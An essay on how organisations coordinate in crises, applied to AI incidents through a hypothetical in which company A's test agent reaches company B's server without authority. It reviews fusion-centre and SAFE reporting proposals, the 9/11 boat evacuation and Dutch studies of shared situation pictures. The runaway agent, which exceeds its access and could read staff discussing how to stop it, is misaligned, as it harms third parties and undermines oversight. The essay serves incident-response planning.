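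The parties must also use terms the same way, or they will misread one another, as A and B might over "contained". The Dutch cabinet listed missing standards and differing terms among the reasons the services could not exchange data. A shared display can make such a misunderstanding worse, because everyone reads the same word and assumes they agree.

The Dutch check for these conditions in advance. About 90 partners now work together around the national crisis management system, and each organisation has to pass a test of its working methods before it connects. That makes them a standing network by the definition used here, so the Dutch experience doesn't show that organisations with no prior arrangement can coordinate through a shared information picture alone. The more modest claim still holds, since a water board that has passed the test can work with a hospital it has never dealt with.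 Each has an agreement with the system, so they don't need one with each other.

AI companies have no equivalent of the Dutch information manager. If A and B both posted to a common log, someone would have to read the entries and notice that they matched, and neither company would want the other to do it. Three proposals from 2026 would give this job to an outside body.

### A fusion centre for AI threats

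*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre, a permanent body in which the US government and frontier developers would combine what they know. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction. She worries most about people misusing AI to make such weapons, and would start with biology. She cites the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 as a warning, because she thinks the company and the government made up the rules as they went along.

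In Hersman's argument, AI developers and intelligence agencies each have only part of the evidence. A developer may see somebody ask a model a series of worrying questions about a virus, but can't tell whether the person is a student or belongs to a weapons programme. An intelligence agency may know about the programme but not about the questions. Hersman says companies need the agencies' intelligence to design safeguards against real threats, and agencies need prompt reports of suspicious behaviour to see patterns.

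Companies would contribute patterns of suspicious activity, dangerous prompts and their models' answers, findings about what the models can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. They would withhold proprietary information and any logs that identify users. The government would contribute classified intelligence. The centre's staff would combine the companies' and government's information, write assessments, run classified tests of models, and pass on warnings in a crisis.

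Hersman envisages a small core of experts who would see the whole picture, all of them US citizens with security clearances. Others would occasionally get one-off access, and everyone else would get versions without the most secret material. She considers it unrealistic to share that material widely within AI companies, which employ many foreign nationals. The engineer on A's night shift would probably never see it.

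The legal part of the proposal is perhaps the most persuasive. Under export-control law, a company that sends a weapons-related finding to the wrong recipient may face criminal charges, so silence is safer. Rivals that pool data may also break competition law. A formal centre could settle who may receive which information, and could combine anonymised data internally so that companies needn't exchange it directly. Hersman also wants a firewall between the centre and anyone who might use the data to punish a company, along with protection from liability for those who share in good faith. On this account, companies can't share more until the law allows it.

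The centre would therefore need a great deal of prior agreement. Hersman wants staff to rotate between government and industry, liaison assignments, shared governance and a series of tabletop exercises. She says the legal frameworks, clearances and access agreements must be "built in advance, not on the fly". She also thinks people need to be in the habit of talking regularly before a crisis. Her proposal is as much for a standing network as for a shared picture, and the picture seems hard to achieve without the network.

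It would not help A and B much. No malicious person directed A's agent, and Hersman leaves AI cybersecurity incidents mainly to the existing Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies in an industry exchange warnings about attacks.

### A federal fusion point

Hersman builds on a similar call by Rosen and Covino in *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They ask the White House to give the role of "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, rather than to a new centre. The office would supply classified intelligence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, would supply what it learns from companies' risk reports and outside evaluations.

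The combined information would go first to CISA and other agencies that defend computer networks, and then, in versions cleared for each audience, to chief AI officers across government and to industry. Unlike the Dutch partners, who all see the situation picture, companies would send in reports and receive finished warnings while the full picture stayed inside the government. That may suit companies that don't want rivals to see their reports, but it means that A could not look for B's break-in, and someone in government would have to find the match and tell them.

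In principle, the fusion point needs fewer standing relationships than Hersman's centre, since agencies already share information under existing authority. But testing is voluntary for models that companies use only internally, and the memo calls for CAISI to negotiate agreements with developers to evaluate those models. Until CAISI has those agreements, the government's information picture could omit the most capable models.

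Two other ideas in Rosen and Covino's memo come closer to the case of A and B. One is an exchange in which the big model and cloud companies would detect and disrupt AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Such a group might well recognise A's agent from its behaviour on B's server, although the exchange is intended for hostile agents. The other is a council, in effect a standing network, that would convene pre-vetted experts once an incident passed a set level of severity.

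### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, deals directly with control incidents. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August. Its drafters came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat, among others. They complain that companies investigate AI failures internally and do not share the lessons.

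Members could include AI developers, businesses that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), government agencies could take part only as observers without control. Members would have to report any case where an AI system entered someone else's system without permission or breached confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authority to do so. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report an incident even if it thought the target was a simulation.

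Near misses may be the most valuable information to share. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), the security specialist Jacob Krell points out that a breach makes headlines, while nobody hears about an agent that tests a boundary and fails. The same behaviour might succeed at another company next week. There is also usually no software patch to issue, so the ordinary system for announcing security flaws doesn't cover these incidents.

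Members would have to keep detailed evidence of an incident. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, logs, the agent's use of tools, the credentials it held, human approvals and a full timeline. A structured review would then check, among other things, whether a cloud or testing supplier had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on. Only SAFE would receive the confidential report. Affected organisations would get a direct warning, and everybody could read the resulting recommendations, tests and detection rules. For agents that reach real systems by mistake, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing traffic by default and automatically stopping an agent when it is unclear which systems the agent may access. A default block might well have kept A's agent off B's server.

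SAFE would be slow to give members a picture of an incident under way. Members would have four business days to send their initial confidential report, 30 days to publish a preliminary account where appropriate, and 90 days to say what they had fixed. If A's engineer understood on Wednesday morning what had happened, SAFE might not hear about it until the following Tuesday, long after B had rebuilt its server. B would get help sooner under another rule in the draft, by which members are to warn affected organisations as soon as possible. That rule is a joint protocol and would work just as well without an exchange. Cybersecurity Dive reports a separate limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. None of these rules would have helped in the original case, because A thought it had a faulty proxy and nothing to report.

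SAFE's backers compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and an NVIDIA executive told Axios that the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, is like a flight recorder. These are different arrangements, since NASA's system collects confidential written accounts from pilots and others, while accident investigators read flight recorders. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA can often avoid a penalty, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose something damaging. Another NVIDIA executive said there had been "very little pushback", but the companies with the most to lose may not have joined.

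OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out. Hugging Face, one of several organisations that OpenAI's models had hacked, helped write the draft, but OpenAI did not. Amazon joined the alliance on the day of the announcement, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, a more neutral host, in September, but SAFE was still only a proposal.

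OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been willing to work with many of the same companies elsewhere. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that all three had joined Akrites, a project whose shared team responds to security flaws in important open-source software. Those flaws are mostly in other people's code, whereas SAFE would ask a developer to hand over the records of its own agent's misconduct.

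## The case for leaving room to improvise

Someone has to decide before a crisis who will file with a registry or join a common log, which means predicting who will matter in that crisis. Many sociologists who study disasters doubt that anyone can do this well. In their accounts, serious crises depart from the plan, people not named in any plan come to help, and responders work out much of their coordination on the spot.

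Kendra and Wachtendorf's *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster* retells an example from a 1970 fire in southern California. The authorities could not cope with the number of evacuees and asked local people for help. An officer of a women's club and her husband volunteered, and were soon tracking donations and giving jobs to newcomers. When tired firefighters began to arrive, the group found them beds, food and clean clothes. It eventually had a first-aid post, a stockroom and a telephone desk. Disaster researchers call this emergence: everyone involved already knew how to make a list or unload a truck, but the organisation was new and nobody had designed it.

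Kendra and Wachtendorf even say that an event that demands no improvisation is not a disaster. If disasters are events that overwhelm routine, then routine will always fall short in them, so part of the argument is true by definition. It is still an open question how many of the incidents facing companies A and B would be disasters in this sense.

They also borrow from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who argued that organisations write plans partly to show that they are in control. He called the least believable ones "fantasy documents". Once a plan serves this purpose, departing from it looks like incompetence, even when the departure is sensible. Mengesha's registry could make this worse, because a company that improved on its filed plan might have to argue to get its bond back.

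### Where incident command fits badly

Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters to which FEMA sent search-and-rescue teams. They called incident command a partial solution that works best when its users belong to a community, the demands are routine for them, and there is little emergence. They concluded that the US government's attempt to build all disaster management around it would probably not succeed as intended.

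These conditions help explain why the system worked so well in the fire department that Bigley and Roberts studied, where the firefighters shared an employer, training and a trade. Two AI companies dealing with a runaway agent would struggle to meet any of these conditions.

A critique in the trade publication FireRescue1 blames the system's failures on the belief that responders can predict and control what happens next. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* instead blames the current version, arguing that the Californian original lost important functions as agencies simplified it for national use. That may well explain some failures, but it does not answer Buck and colleagues' point about community, because a fuller manual would not create working relationships among responders who don't know each other.

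### The boats of 11 September

The best-known example of improvisation is the evacuation of lower Manhattan by boat on 11 September 2001. Subways and bridges closed after the attack, and crowds gathered along the seawall at the southern end of the island. *Study focuses on 9/11 evacuation of Manhattan by water* (UDaily, 2006) reports that the Coast Guard first told boats to stand by, then to move into position, and finally asked all available boats to help. According to Mulvaney's history of the day, that request went out at 10:45, after boats had already been at work for nearly two hours. Between 300,000 and 500,000 people left by water over about ten hours.

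Kendra and Wachtendorf interviewed 100 people who took part. An excerpt from their book *American Dunkirk*, published in Power & Motoryacht, describes how the fleet organized itself. Dennis Miano, a dinner-cruise captain, didn't have enough crew for his large boat, so he took on a sailboat owner and two foreign tourists with no experience at sea. The Coast Guard directed his company's first trip, and after that the company's captains chose where to land. By evening, their boats held stretchers for the injured and meals for firefighters. Kendra told Delaware Public Media (2016) that people had broken the disaster into "bite-size chunks". A captain didn't need to understand the attack to see a crowd on a seawall and know how many people his boat could carry.

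The Coast Guard improvised too. The Maritime Executive's *Remembering 9/11* describes how Lieutenant Michael Day, who had no plan for such an attack, used the one for OPSAIL 2000, a gathering of tall ships, because it listed evacuation points and places for ambulances. He directed traffic from a harbour pilots' boat, and one of the pilots had happened to arrive for a meeting that morning. When somebody objected that his team was refuelling vehicles without a permit, Day cited a legal doctrine he had just made up. Waterfront inspectors had permission to let boats carry more passengers than their certificates allowed.

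Improvising also caused problems. Coast Guard and police boats repeatedly stopped the dinner-cruise crews on their way to help, because nobody had a quick way to tell a volunteer from a threat. Later, relief supplies reached the piers faster than Day's team could hand them out. But the evacuation itself went remarkably well. The journalist Jessica DuLong reported in HuffPost that Kendra and Wachtendorf thought it succeeded because it was spontaneous and largely undirected.

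### What was already there

People who favour prior agreement reply that improvisation depends on preparation. The harbour crews could depart from their routine because they had an established one to work from, much as a jazz musician can depart from a tune after years of practice. Kendra and Wachtendorf accept much of this, writing in their chapter that preparation increases the ability to improvise. Day himself said afterwards that he had learned the value of "building your bridges before you need them".

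*Utilizing Traditional Environmental Knowledge in Industrialized Nations to Assist in Disaster Evacuations* (Lea, 2013) returns to the interviews to find out what knowledge the mariners had used. Its findings and the other accounts show what the harbour had that morning and what it lacked.

| | Already there | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | The OPSAIL plan; a search-and-rescue plan that covered ferry accidents | A plan to clear Manhattan by boat; any role for mariners in the city's evacuation plan |
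| Ties | Daily talk on the harbour radio, through which captains knew one another's names and voices; joint emergency exercises | Earlier work together, for many of those involved |
| Skills | Knowledge of tides, depths and disused piers; compulsory Coast Guard training; for some, experience of evacuating people after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing | Training for a mass evacuation |
| Equipment | Boats, radios, fuel and lifejackets | Proper docks along much of the seawall; reliable telephones |
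| Authority | The Coast Guard's power over passenger limits; a strong custom, backed by law, of helping people in distress at sea | Anyone in charge of the whole evacuation |

The reply is about half right. The crews relied heavily on what they already had, but little of it came from planning for this kind of event. Most captains had never heard of the two partial plans, and their ties came mainly from ordinary work. Even the Coast Guard's officers disagreed about how much they owed to planning. One called the evacuation "ad hoc," while another called it an extension of the search-and-rescue plan. In their research on fast response, Schakel and Wolbers mention a similar idea, that patterns people learn in daily operations shape what they do in extreme ones.

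The harbour was only partly a standing network as defined here. It was closer to a group of people in the same trade who could work together when they had to. They had a common radio channel, some shared rules and some practice working together, but they had not agreed who would do what in an evacuation.

Lea interviewed people who had taken part and was looking for knowledge that mariners pass down to one another, so she was likely to find it. Her interviews can't show how many captains had the same radio, training and friends but stayed at the dock. Many of the people and organisations involved had also never worked together before, according to a summary of the research grant on Grantome.

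Strangers may have other grounds for trusting one another. *Working Together* (Wukich, 2011), a study of emergency agencies in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that managers judged possible partners by visible signs of competence, such as staffing, equipment, response times and even appearance. A tugboat captain can watch a stranger bring a ferry alongside and decide in a minute whether to trust her, but B's security lead has much less to go on when a caller claims to be an engineer at A.

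### Working from different pictures

The boat captains did not share a picture of the whole event, and some researchers think this matters less than advocates of shared displays suppose. *Introducing a Fragmentation Perspective on Coordination in Crisis Management* (Wolbers, Boersma and Groenewegen, 2018) draws on observations of 40 Dutch exercises and 56 interviews with officers and experts. It found that police, fire and medical officers often coordinated by dividing the work. They worked around procedures, delegated tasks and left each danger to whoever had the right expertise. As a result, different groups acted on different understandings of the same event.

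In one exercise, carbon monoxide was leaking in a nursing home, and a fire officer on his way there needed more crews to evacuate it. He declared a "very large fire" because that automatically brought four engines and was the quickest way to get the crews. They cleared the building quickly. But the medical officer heard about a fire and asked specialist centres to free up beds for burns victims, while the police prepared to clear a route to the hospital. After 40 minutes, the rumour the fire officer had started got back to him, and he asked whether there was a fire.

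In another exercise, involving a fire at a youth hostel, the fire officer reported 40 children and ten staff. The medical officer had heard 50 children and ten staff, so she planned for 60 people and called 26 ambulances. She also insisted that the final count was hers to make. She may have called too many ambulances, but she did not have to wait for the two services to agree on a number.

Wolbers and colleagues see advantages in this. Several teams can work at once without first agreeing on what is happening, and fewer people have to approve each decision. Specialists who disagree have to explain what each of them knows. But it can also go badly, as a third exercise showed. A plane had crashed beside a fuel truck, and the medical officer wanted to know whether her staff were in danger. One fire officer knew from a heat camera that the truck was half empty, but told her only after an argument.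 Another said he didn't see why she needed to know.

The study gives good evidence that officers work this way and often get by, but weaker evidence that they do better this way, because it has no comparison with teams that kept a common understanding. The false alarm over burns beds happened in an exercise, but in a real disaster it might have delayed somebody's treatment. The researchers checked their findings against the officers' experience of real incidents, and they admit it is unclear when boundaries between services help or harm. Kalkman (2023), in *Coordination*, also reports that frontline responders frequently choose to divide the work, but they may do so because it is easier. Wolbers himself sounded more worried in Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Responding to terror*, which calls fragmentation one of the least understood problems in crisis management.

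### Why AI incidents are hard to script

AI incidents seem hard to plan for in detail. There are few past cases to learn from, and the categories of incident are unsettled. An agent can act faster than people can confer. The cause may also still be active during the response, and may react to it. Unlike a fire, an agent with access to A's internal chat could read the engineers' discussion of how to stop it.

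Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts about which security work should come first. They warn that traditional security measures may not be enough when AI agents act against the systems they run on. Under a typical plan for responding to a break-in, the security team finds the intruder's way in, closes it and restores the machines from a clean backup. But a company's own agent is already inside with permission, and if the restored machines run the same model, the agent may do the same thing again.

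The paper also calls for response plans that suit AI supply chains, in which one company may train a model, another may host it and a third may deploy it as an agent. Even if each company has a good plan for its own part, it may not know who can switch the agent off.

These experts still see some value in planning. They ranked response frameworks and playbooks third among all the priorities for cost-effectiveness, although not in the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or tools for monitoring agents, and they would gain if the industry adopted some of the paper's other recommendations.

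Improvising takes time, so the speed of an incident is a reason to have detailed instructions, even if its novelty is a reason against them. The harbour crews had about ten hours, but A's agent finished in forty minutes, before anybody noticed. Only something A had set up beforehand, such as an automatic block on outgoing traffic, could have kept the agent out of B's files. People can improvise the later work of tracing what the agent did and repairing the damage.

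Even then, they would not be able to see where to go, as the mariners in the harbour could. A researcher who could explain the agent's behaviour in five minutes can't help with an incident she hasn't heard about.

### Agreeing on process and agreeing on content

Part of the dispute comes from treating all advance agreements alike. Some cover process, such as who calls whom (A must ring B within four hours, for example), who can convene a meeting and who may stop a test. Others cover content, meaning what the companies will do about the incident. B's plan to wipe and rebuild its server is about content, and it suits a break-in by an ordinary thief but not one by a rival's stray agent.

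In New York, process worked better than the city's evacuation plan, which assumed that cars and trains would be running, but they were not. The harbour radio and the Coast Guard's ability to summon boats were useful even though no one had foreseen the event. The OPSAIL plan helped because Day used it as a list of useful places and ignored its original purpose.

Procedures can also fail, especially when they depend on something the crisis has damaged. On 11 September 2001, staff had to evacuate New York's emergency operations centre at 7 World Trade Center, which later collapsed. They eventually rebuilt the centre on a cruise-ship pier that the city had booked for a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September. An AI company would take a similar risk if it kept its emergency contacts only on a system its agent could alter.

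In the nursing-home exercise, the fire officer needed four engines but under the procedure had to declare a fire to get them, so his request misstated the problem. Companies could avoid this by letting an engineer summon the others without saying what kind of incident it is. A's engineer might then say only that she has seen forty minutes of traffic she can't explain. It would also help if anyone could call a meeting on a hunch, without waiting for a trigger.

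Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes settling reporting thresholds, secure channels, and who diagnoses and who decides before an incident, but leaving the interpretation open. In the first six hours, the company would save its logs and record what the model did before settling on an explanation. A's engineer did the reverse when she changed the proxy setting and moved on. Xiyue offers this untested proposal as an early draft for criticism, but it identifies steps that should still be useful in most unexpected incidents. Copying the logs is useful whether the cause turns out to be a proxy, a thief or an agent. Pausing the model is also often sensible whatever the cause, though less so if a hospital is relying on it.

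Getting the right people on a call achieves little if none of them has the authority to act. The Coast Guard's inspectors could use their judgement about overloaded boats because their superiors had allowed them to. A's engineer, on a call at three in the morning, would need similar permission in advance to give a competitor a network address and a time.

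## What studies of shared information systems found

Advocates of a shared picture claim that if all responders can see the same facts, they should understand the emergency better and so coordinate better. Researchers have looked for this effect in real emergencies, field exercises, virtual-reality exercises and a controlled experiment. They have found modest support for it and learned rather more about how a shared picture fails.

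A shared information system can fail in three ways. Suppose companies A and B have a common log. First, people may not post what they know. A's engineer might leave out odd traffic because she thinks it is trivial. Second, others may misread what is posted. B's security lead might misunderstand a word such as "contained". Third, both companies may understand what an agent did and still disagree about what to do. B might want A to stop all its tests for a week, while A wants to resume them that afternoon.

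### Effects on awareness and performance

Sophronides, Steenbruggen and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical approach to the assessment of the effectiveness of network-centric support*, tested the claim with emergency professionals in a Dutch flood exercise. The participants first rated the information they got from their everyday systems, which pass it up and down each agency's chain of command. They then worked through flood scenarios with a net-centric system and rated that. Their answers suggest that the net-centric system tended to improve information-sharing. But these ratings were opinions, and they compared a system the participants had just tried with their memory of ordinary work. The researchers recommend that agencies introduce such systems in stages, with strong involvement from senior officers.

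*Improving situation awareness in crisis response teams* (Van de Walle, Brugghemans and Comes, 2016) reports a controlled experiment with experienced Belgian officers. Each team had a police officer, a fire officer, a medical officer and a general coordinator. The team spent 50 minutes responding to a simulated emergency, either a derailed train leaking chemicals near a group of boy scouts or a firebomb attack on a crowded bar.

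The researchers varied whether teams received a summary of the situation every five minutes and how incoming information was routed. The summary contained nothing new. In some teams, all incoming information went to the coordinator, who decided what to pass on. In the others, each officer received the information meant for his or her own service. The summary was a very simple shared picture, and the coordinator's job was a very simple version of an agreed role.

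Every ten minutes the exercise paused, and the participants rated their own situational awareness (SA) with a standard formula:

SA = U − (D − A)

U is how well they understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded, and A is how much attention they had available. Each runs from 1 to 7, so the result ranges from −5 to 13.

| What the team had | Average awareness, whole team | Average awareness, coordinators only |
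|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.43 | 2.30 |
| Summaries | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| All information through the coordinator | 4.73 | 3.70 |
| Both | 3.48 | 0.70 |

Each change seemed to help by itself, but teams with both did no better than teams with neither. The coordinators' scores suggest that the combination overloaded them. When they had to handle the summaries on top of all the raw information, they rated the demand on their attention at 6.75 out of 7, and their own awareness fell sharply.

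For the whole team, only the coordinator's effect was statistically significant, and even that result is less certain than it appears, because each condition had only four team sessions and the analysis treated 80 ratings as independent although each person had given five of them. Self-ratings would also miss the people Endsley worried about most, those who are confident in a wrong picture of the situation.

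A better test would score what teams achieve. *Multidisciplinary emergency management* (van Ruijven, 2016), a doctoral thesis at Delft, did this for 20 virtual-reality exercises in the Dutch province of Zeeland. The scenarios included a chemical accident in a road tunnel and carbon monoxide aboard a ship in port. Van Ruijven gave points when responders carried out a task and when they achieved a result, and checked the scores against participants' own evaluations. He then mapped who had talked to whom and for how long, and studied video of selected episodes.

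Van Ruijven tried to explain the scores by four processes. Two of them, situational awareness and emergent coordination (responders sorting out who does what as they go along), take place mainly in the field. The other two, collective sensemaking and emergency decision-making, matter most in the command team's meetings, where officers work out together what is happening and then decide what to do. He concluded that awareness mattered most early on in the field, coordination became more important later, and sensemaking was crucial in the command team's first meeting.

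How much an officer communicated had no relation to performance, but the officer's position in the network mattered a little. During the middle stage of the response, officers who connected people not otherwise in touch tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.274, which accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation in performance, and some of it may be due to chance because van Ruijven tried several measures at three stages.

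Spending a long time talking to people who had little to do with the task seemed to hurt a service's performance. Van Ruijven compared four high-scoring services with four low-scoring ones in the same scenarios, and found that three of the low scorers did this and none of the high scorers did. He also saw that the officers who knew most sometimes cut themselves off from other people's questions, which let them get their own work done but harmed the response as a whole. Short meetings in the field helped because they informed many people at once.

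A good display might do the same without anyone leaving their post, but van Ruijven did not compare teams with and without one. He also inferred situational awareness from communication instead of measuring it directly. And because the feared complications in his scenarios never happened, the scoring rewarded quick, bold decisions that could have gone badly in a real emergency.

A smaller study had a similar result. Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018) filmed twelve crisis teams dealing with a simulated traffic accident and leaking chemicals at the Port of Rotterdam. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams*, the order in which a team shared information predicted its performance, but the amount did not. These results are evidence against the idea that more sharing is better. A shared picture may still help by letting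 people get what they need without interrupting one another.

### When people do not post

The Dutch committee of 2005 had identified lack of shared access to information as the main obstacle to a joint response. Two years later, Bharosa, Lee and Janssen observed six exercises at the Port of Rotterdam in which responders had a shared map, a tool for sending situation reports between agencies, a common radio system and a joint control-room log (*Challenges and obstacles in sharing and coordinating information during multi-agency disaster response*, 2009). Each exercise had about 30 participants and lasted about three hours. Four involved a gas leak at a factory near a residential area, and two involved explosions on a cruise ship with the Dutch royal family aboard.

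Control-room staff from the police, fire, ambulance and harbour services sat in the same room but shared little information, because nobody had formally settled how to pass it between services. Many of the people who ran the systems sent out information only when asked. One on-scene leader ignored the map his information manager had prepared and planned the route on paper, because earlier experience had made him distrust the system.

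The researchers then surveyed the participants, and 75 of the 180 gave usable answers. Of these, 57 per cent disagreed that the teams had shared information very successfully. Almost all (96 per cent) thought that access to other agencies' information was important for their own station's performance, but 36 per cent thought that sharing their own information was unnecessary for that performance. About three-quarters believed that a law or regulation obliged them to share, so a legal duty was evidently not enough to ensure sharing. Two-thirds said they got no emotional reward when sharing led to good results, and a similar number said their station received no public credit when its information helped others.

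Bharosa and colleagues sorted the obstacles into three levels and drew six propositions from them.

| Level | Obstacles | Propositions: agencies will share more if |
|---|---|---|
| Community (the whole response) | Information had to pass through control rooms that could filter out something important; nobody measured or rewarded sharing | they have incentives to share; they all get a fair part of the systems' benefits |
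| Agency | Staff did not know what other agencies needed, and feared distracting them; support for sharing varied from station to station | they understand one another's work; their own norms favour sharing |
| Individual | People had too much to read, distrusted the systems and found them awkward | the systems are easy to use; the systems are part of daily work |

The proposition about fairness is weakly supported. People who thought the systems gave fair value to all the agencies were somewhat more satisfied with them (a correlation of 0.235), but people who thought the systems were valuable to the community as a whole were not. If rival developers feel the same way, and a common log mostly helps one company, the others could stop taking part even if the log does a lot of good overall.

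The researchers present the propositions as ideas for others to test. They could not record the communications or obtain the systems' logs, so the figure for unsuccessful sharing reflects the participants' opinion, and the amount of information actually shared is unknown. The software is also old, and most participants had seen the map system only in a demonstration beforehand. Their complaints about it may not apply to a modern system, including the complaint from 89 per cent of them that sharing through the systems took extra effort. The software is less likely to explain their belief that other agencies' information mattered more than their own.

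### When people post and others misread

Treurniet and Wolbers (2020), in *Codifying a crisis*, examine what happens after people post information. Treurniet is not opposed to net-centric working, and later wrote the current Dutch framework for it. They borrow a distinction between facts, interpretations of the facts, and what those interpretations imply for each party's interests. For example, a crack in a wall is a fact, and an engineer may interpret it as a sign that the wall will fall. That interpretation has different implications for the family next door, who want to go home, and for the official who will be blamed if the wall falls on them. Shared pictures mostly contain facts, such as the existence of the crack, rather than interpretations or their implications.

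One study examined three real emergencies in the Dutch town of Alphen aan den Rijn, using control-room records, logs from the national crisis system where these existed, and long interviews with six officers. In one of them, a 2010 gas explosion wrecked part of a block of flats and left residents needing shelter. Control-room staff began to arrange shelter 29 minutes after the first call. Eight minutes later the municipality started its own search under its own plan, and three minutes after that the police started another. A church then offered shelter without being asked.

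Everybody was fairly quick to pass on what they were doing, but the confusion lasted another 70 minutes, and responders moved the residents to a second shelter and then back. One control-room entry names the church in capital letters with three exclamation marks, but naming a shelter apparently did not make clear whether other people should drop their own plans. The case is a weak test of a shared picture because the on-scene command team did not yet have access to the national system. It shows more about how messages can go wrong even when people send them quickly than about how a working display can go wrong.

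In Norway, Steen-Tveit (2022) came to a similar view in *From Common Operational Picture to Common Situational Understanding*, which drew on interviews, recordings of emergency radio traffic, surveys and observation of exercises. She found that a shared picture holds factual information, but organisations with different tasks may each concentrate on the part that concerns them. They can therefore have the same picture without a common understanding. The medical officer in the Dutch nursing-home exercise, who heard "very large fire" and prepared for burns, had an accurate report of what the fire officer declared.

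Steen-Tveit recommends frequent joint exercises with simple scenarios, a shared picture, and a secure radio channel for discussing what the facts mean. She also suggests a short rule for the facts that every level of command needs: the incident, its exact position, the resources, and an objective description. These suggestions are sensible, but her study is qualitative and does not show whether organisations that adopt all three elements respond better.

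### When people understand and disagree

The second emergency in Alphen was a shooting at the De Ridderhof shopping mall in 2011, in which seven people died, including the gunman. Responders found a letter in the gunman's car that threatened to bomb several of the town's malls. The on-scene commander stopped the forensic work at De Ridderhof at once and evacuated the building. Teams elsewhere spent two and a half hours discussing which malls to evacuate and posted their progress in the shared system. They decided that De Ridderhof was not under threat and the investigators could go back in.

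The investigators refused to do so until an explosives specialist had searched the building. The remote teams still saw no need for a search. According to the commander, the investigators asked, "Does the strategic team decide that it is safe?" The facts were already in the shared system. Only the investigators would be in the building if it proved unsafe, and the two sides disagreed about how much risk was acceptable and who had the right to judge it.

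In 2015, two cranes on floating pontoons fell onto houses and shops while lifting a bridge deck. Responders evacuated 35 nearby properties in addition to the four the cranes had hit. At about ten that evening, the tactical commander, who was working away from the scene, called the on-scene commander to ask why some residents could not go home yet. The on-scene commander replied that his people did not know whether the rubble was stable and could not find out any faster.

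By noon the next day, 28 of the evacuated properties were back in use or had been declared safe to enter. When the on-scene commander returned, he found the wreckage still moving and learned that nobody had calculated its stability, so he ordered residents out again. The problem was partly a misreading, since a list of addresses does not show how unsure people at the scene are, and partly a conflict between keeping residents safe and letting them get on with their lives. In his interview, the commander accepted that both aims mattered. He complained that the shared system handled only facts, and said the tactical team should have asked what his information meant and how it could help.

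Official evaluations judged all three responses successful in several respects, and the tactical commander thought the net-centric method had made them more coherent. Treurniet and Wolbers do not conclude that the Dutch system failed. Three cases from one town cannot show how often such disputes happen, and the officers were recalling some of the cases years later. Still, the logs record what people posted at the time, so the study is better evidence than a survey of opinions.

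### What technology can mend

The best-known figures supporting the argument against relying on technology come from *Cause and Effect* (Ganji, Wilson and colleagues, 2019). The study analysed notes from Cascadia Rising, a four-day US exercise in June 2016 that simulated a magnitude 9 earthquake and a tsunami in the Pacific Northwest. One trained observer took the notes in the emergency operations centre of Kitsap County, Washington. Her notes from two days contained 45 breakdowns in cooperation or information-sharing. Four analysts classified each breakdown twice, once by what it looked like and once by what had caused it.

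Thirteen of the 45 breakdowns looked like computer problems, but the analysts traced only five of those to the computers. The most common cause overall was an unclear process (12 cases), meaning that people did not know how to do something. In ten more cases, people had a process but it did not work or they did not follow it. Ganji and colleagues conclude that spending on better technology for joint disaster work would probably be misdirected.

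Their figures don't quite support this. Of the eight apparent computer problems they attributed to other causes, three involved systems that did not work well together, which most people would call a technical fault. In another four, staff struggled to mark damage on a digital map. The analysts blamed an unclear process because clearer instructions would have saved the staff a lot of time, but a user might reasonably have blamed the software. The last was a function that nobody had set up in time. The study also draws on one observer's notes from one county, and the analysts had to infer the causes.

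Other breakdowns did not involve computers. The county could not declare an emergency because nobody could reach the commissioner who had to sign the declaration, and this delayed other work. Planners who received two confusing paper messages tried to identify the sender from the handwriting and ink colour. When the researchers told disaster practitioners that the causes were mostly not technical, the practitioners usually said they already knew.

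Technology can partly address the failure to post. A system that people already use every day is easier to use in a crisis, and some information can be added to the shared picture automatically. If A's network had sent an alert to a common log whenever traffic left the test environment, the log would have recorded the traffic even though the engineer blamed a proxy. But someone at A would first have to agree to connect the network to a log that B can read. Many of the Rotterdam responders saw little reason to share their information, even though they worked for public agencies.

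A shared system can also prevent some misreading. An entry form could require the sender to mark a shelter as suggested, planned or final, and software could flag two entries that share a network address. But people have to agree on what the labels mean before anyone can build the form. In Kitsap County, press officers wanted to track minor events in the same software that the state used, but the two versions had no standard definition of a "significant event", so one version could not track everything the other did. Because a form cannot capture all meaning, Treurniet and Wolbers suggest direct radio, telephone and video links alongside the shared system.

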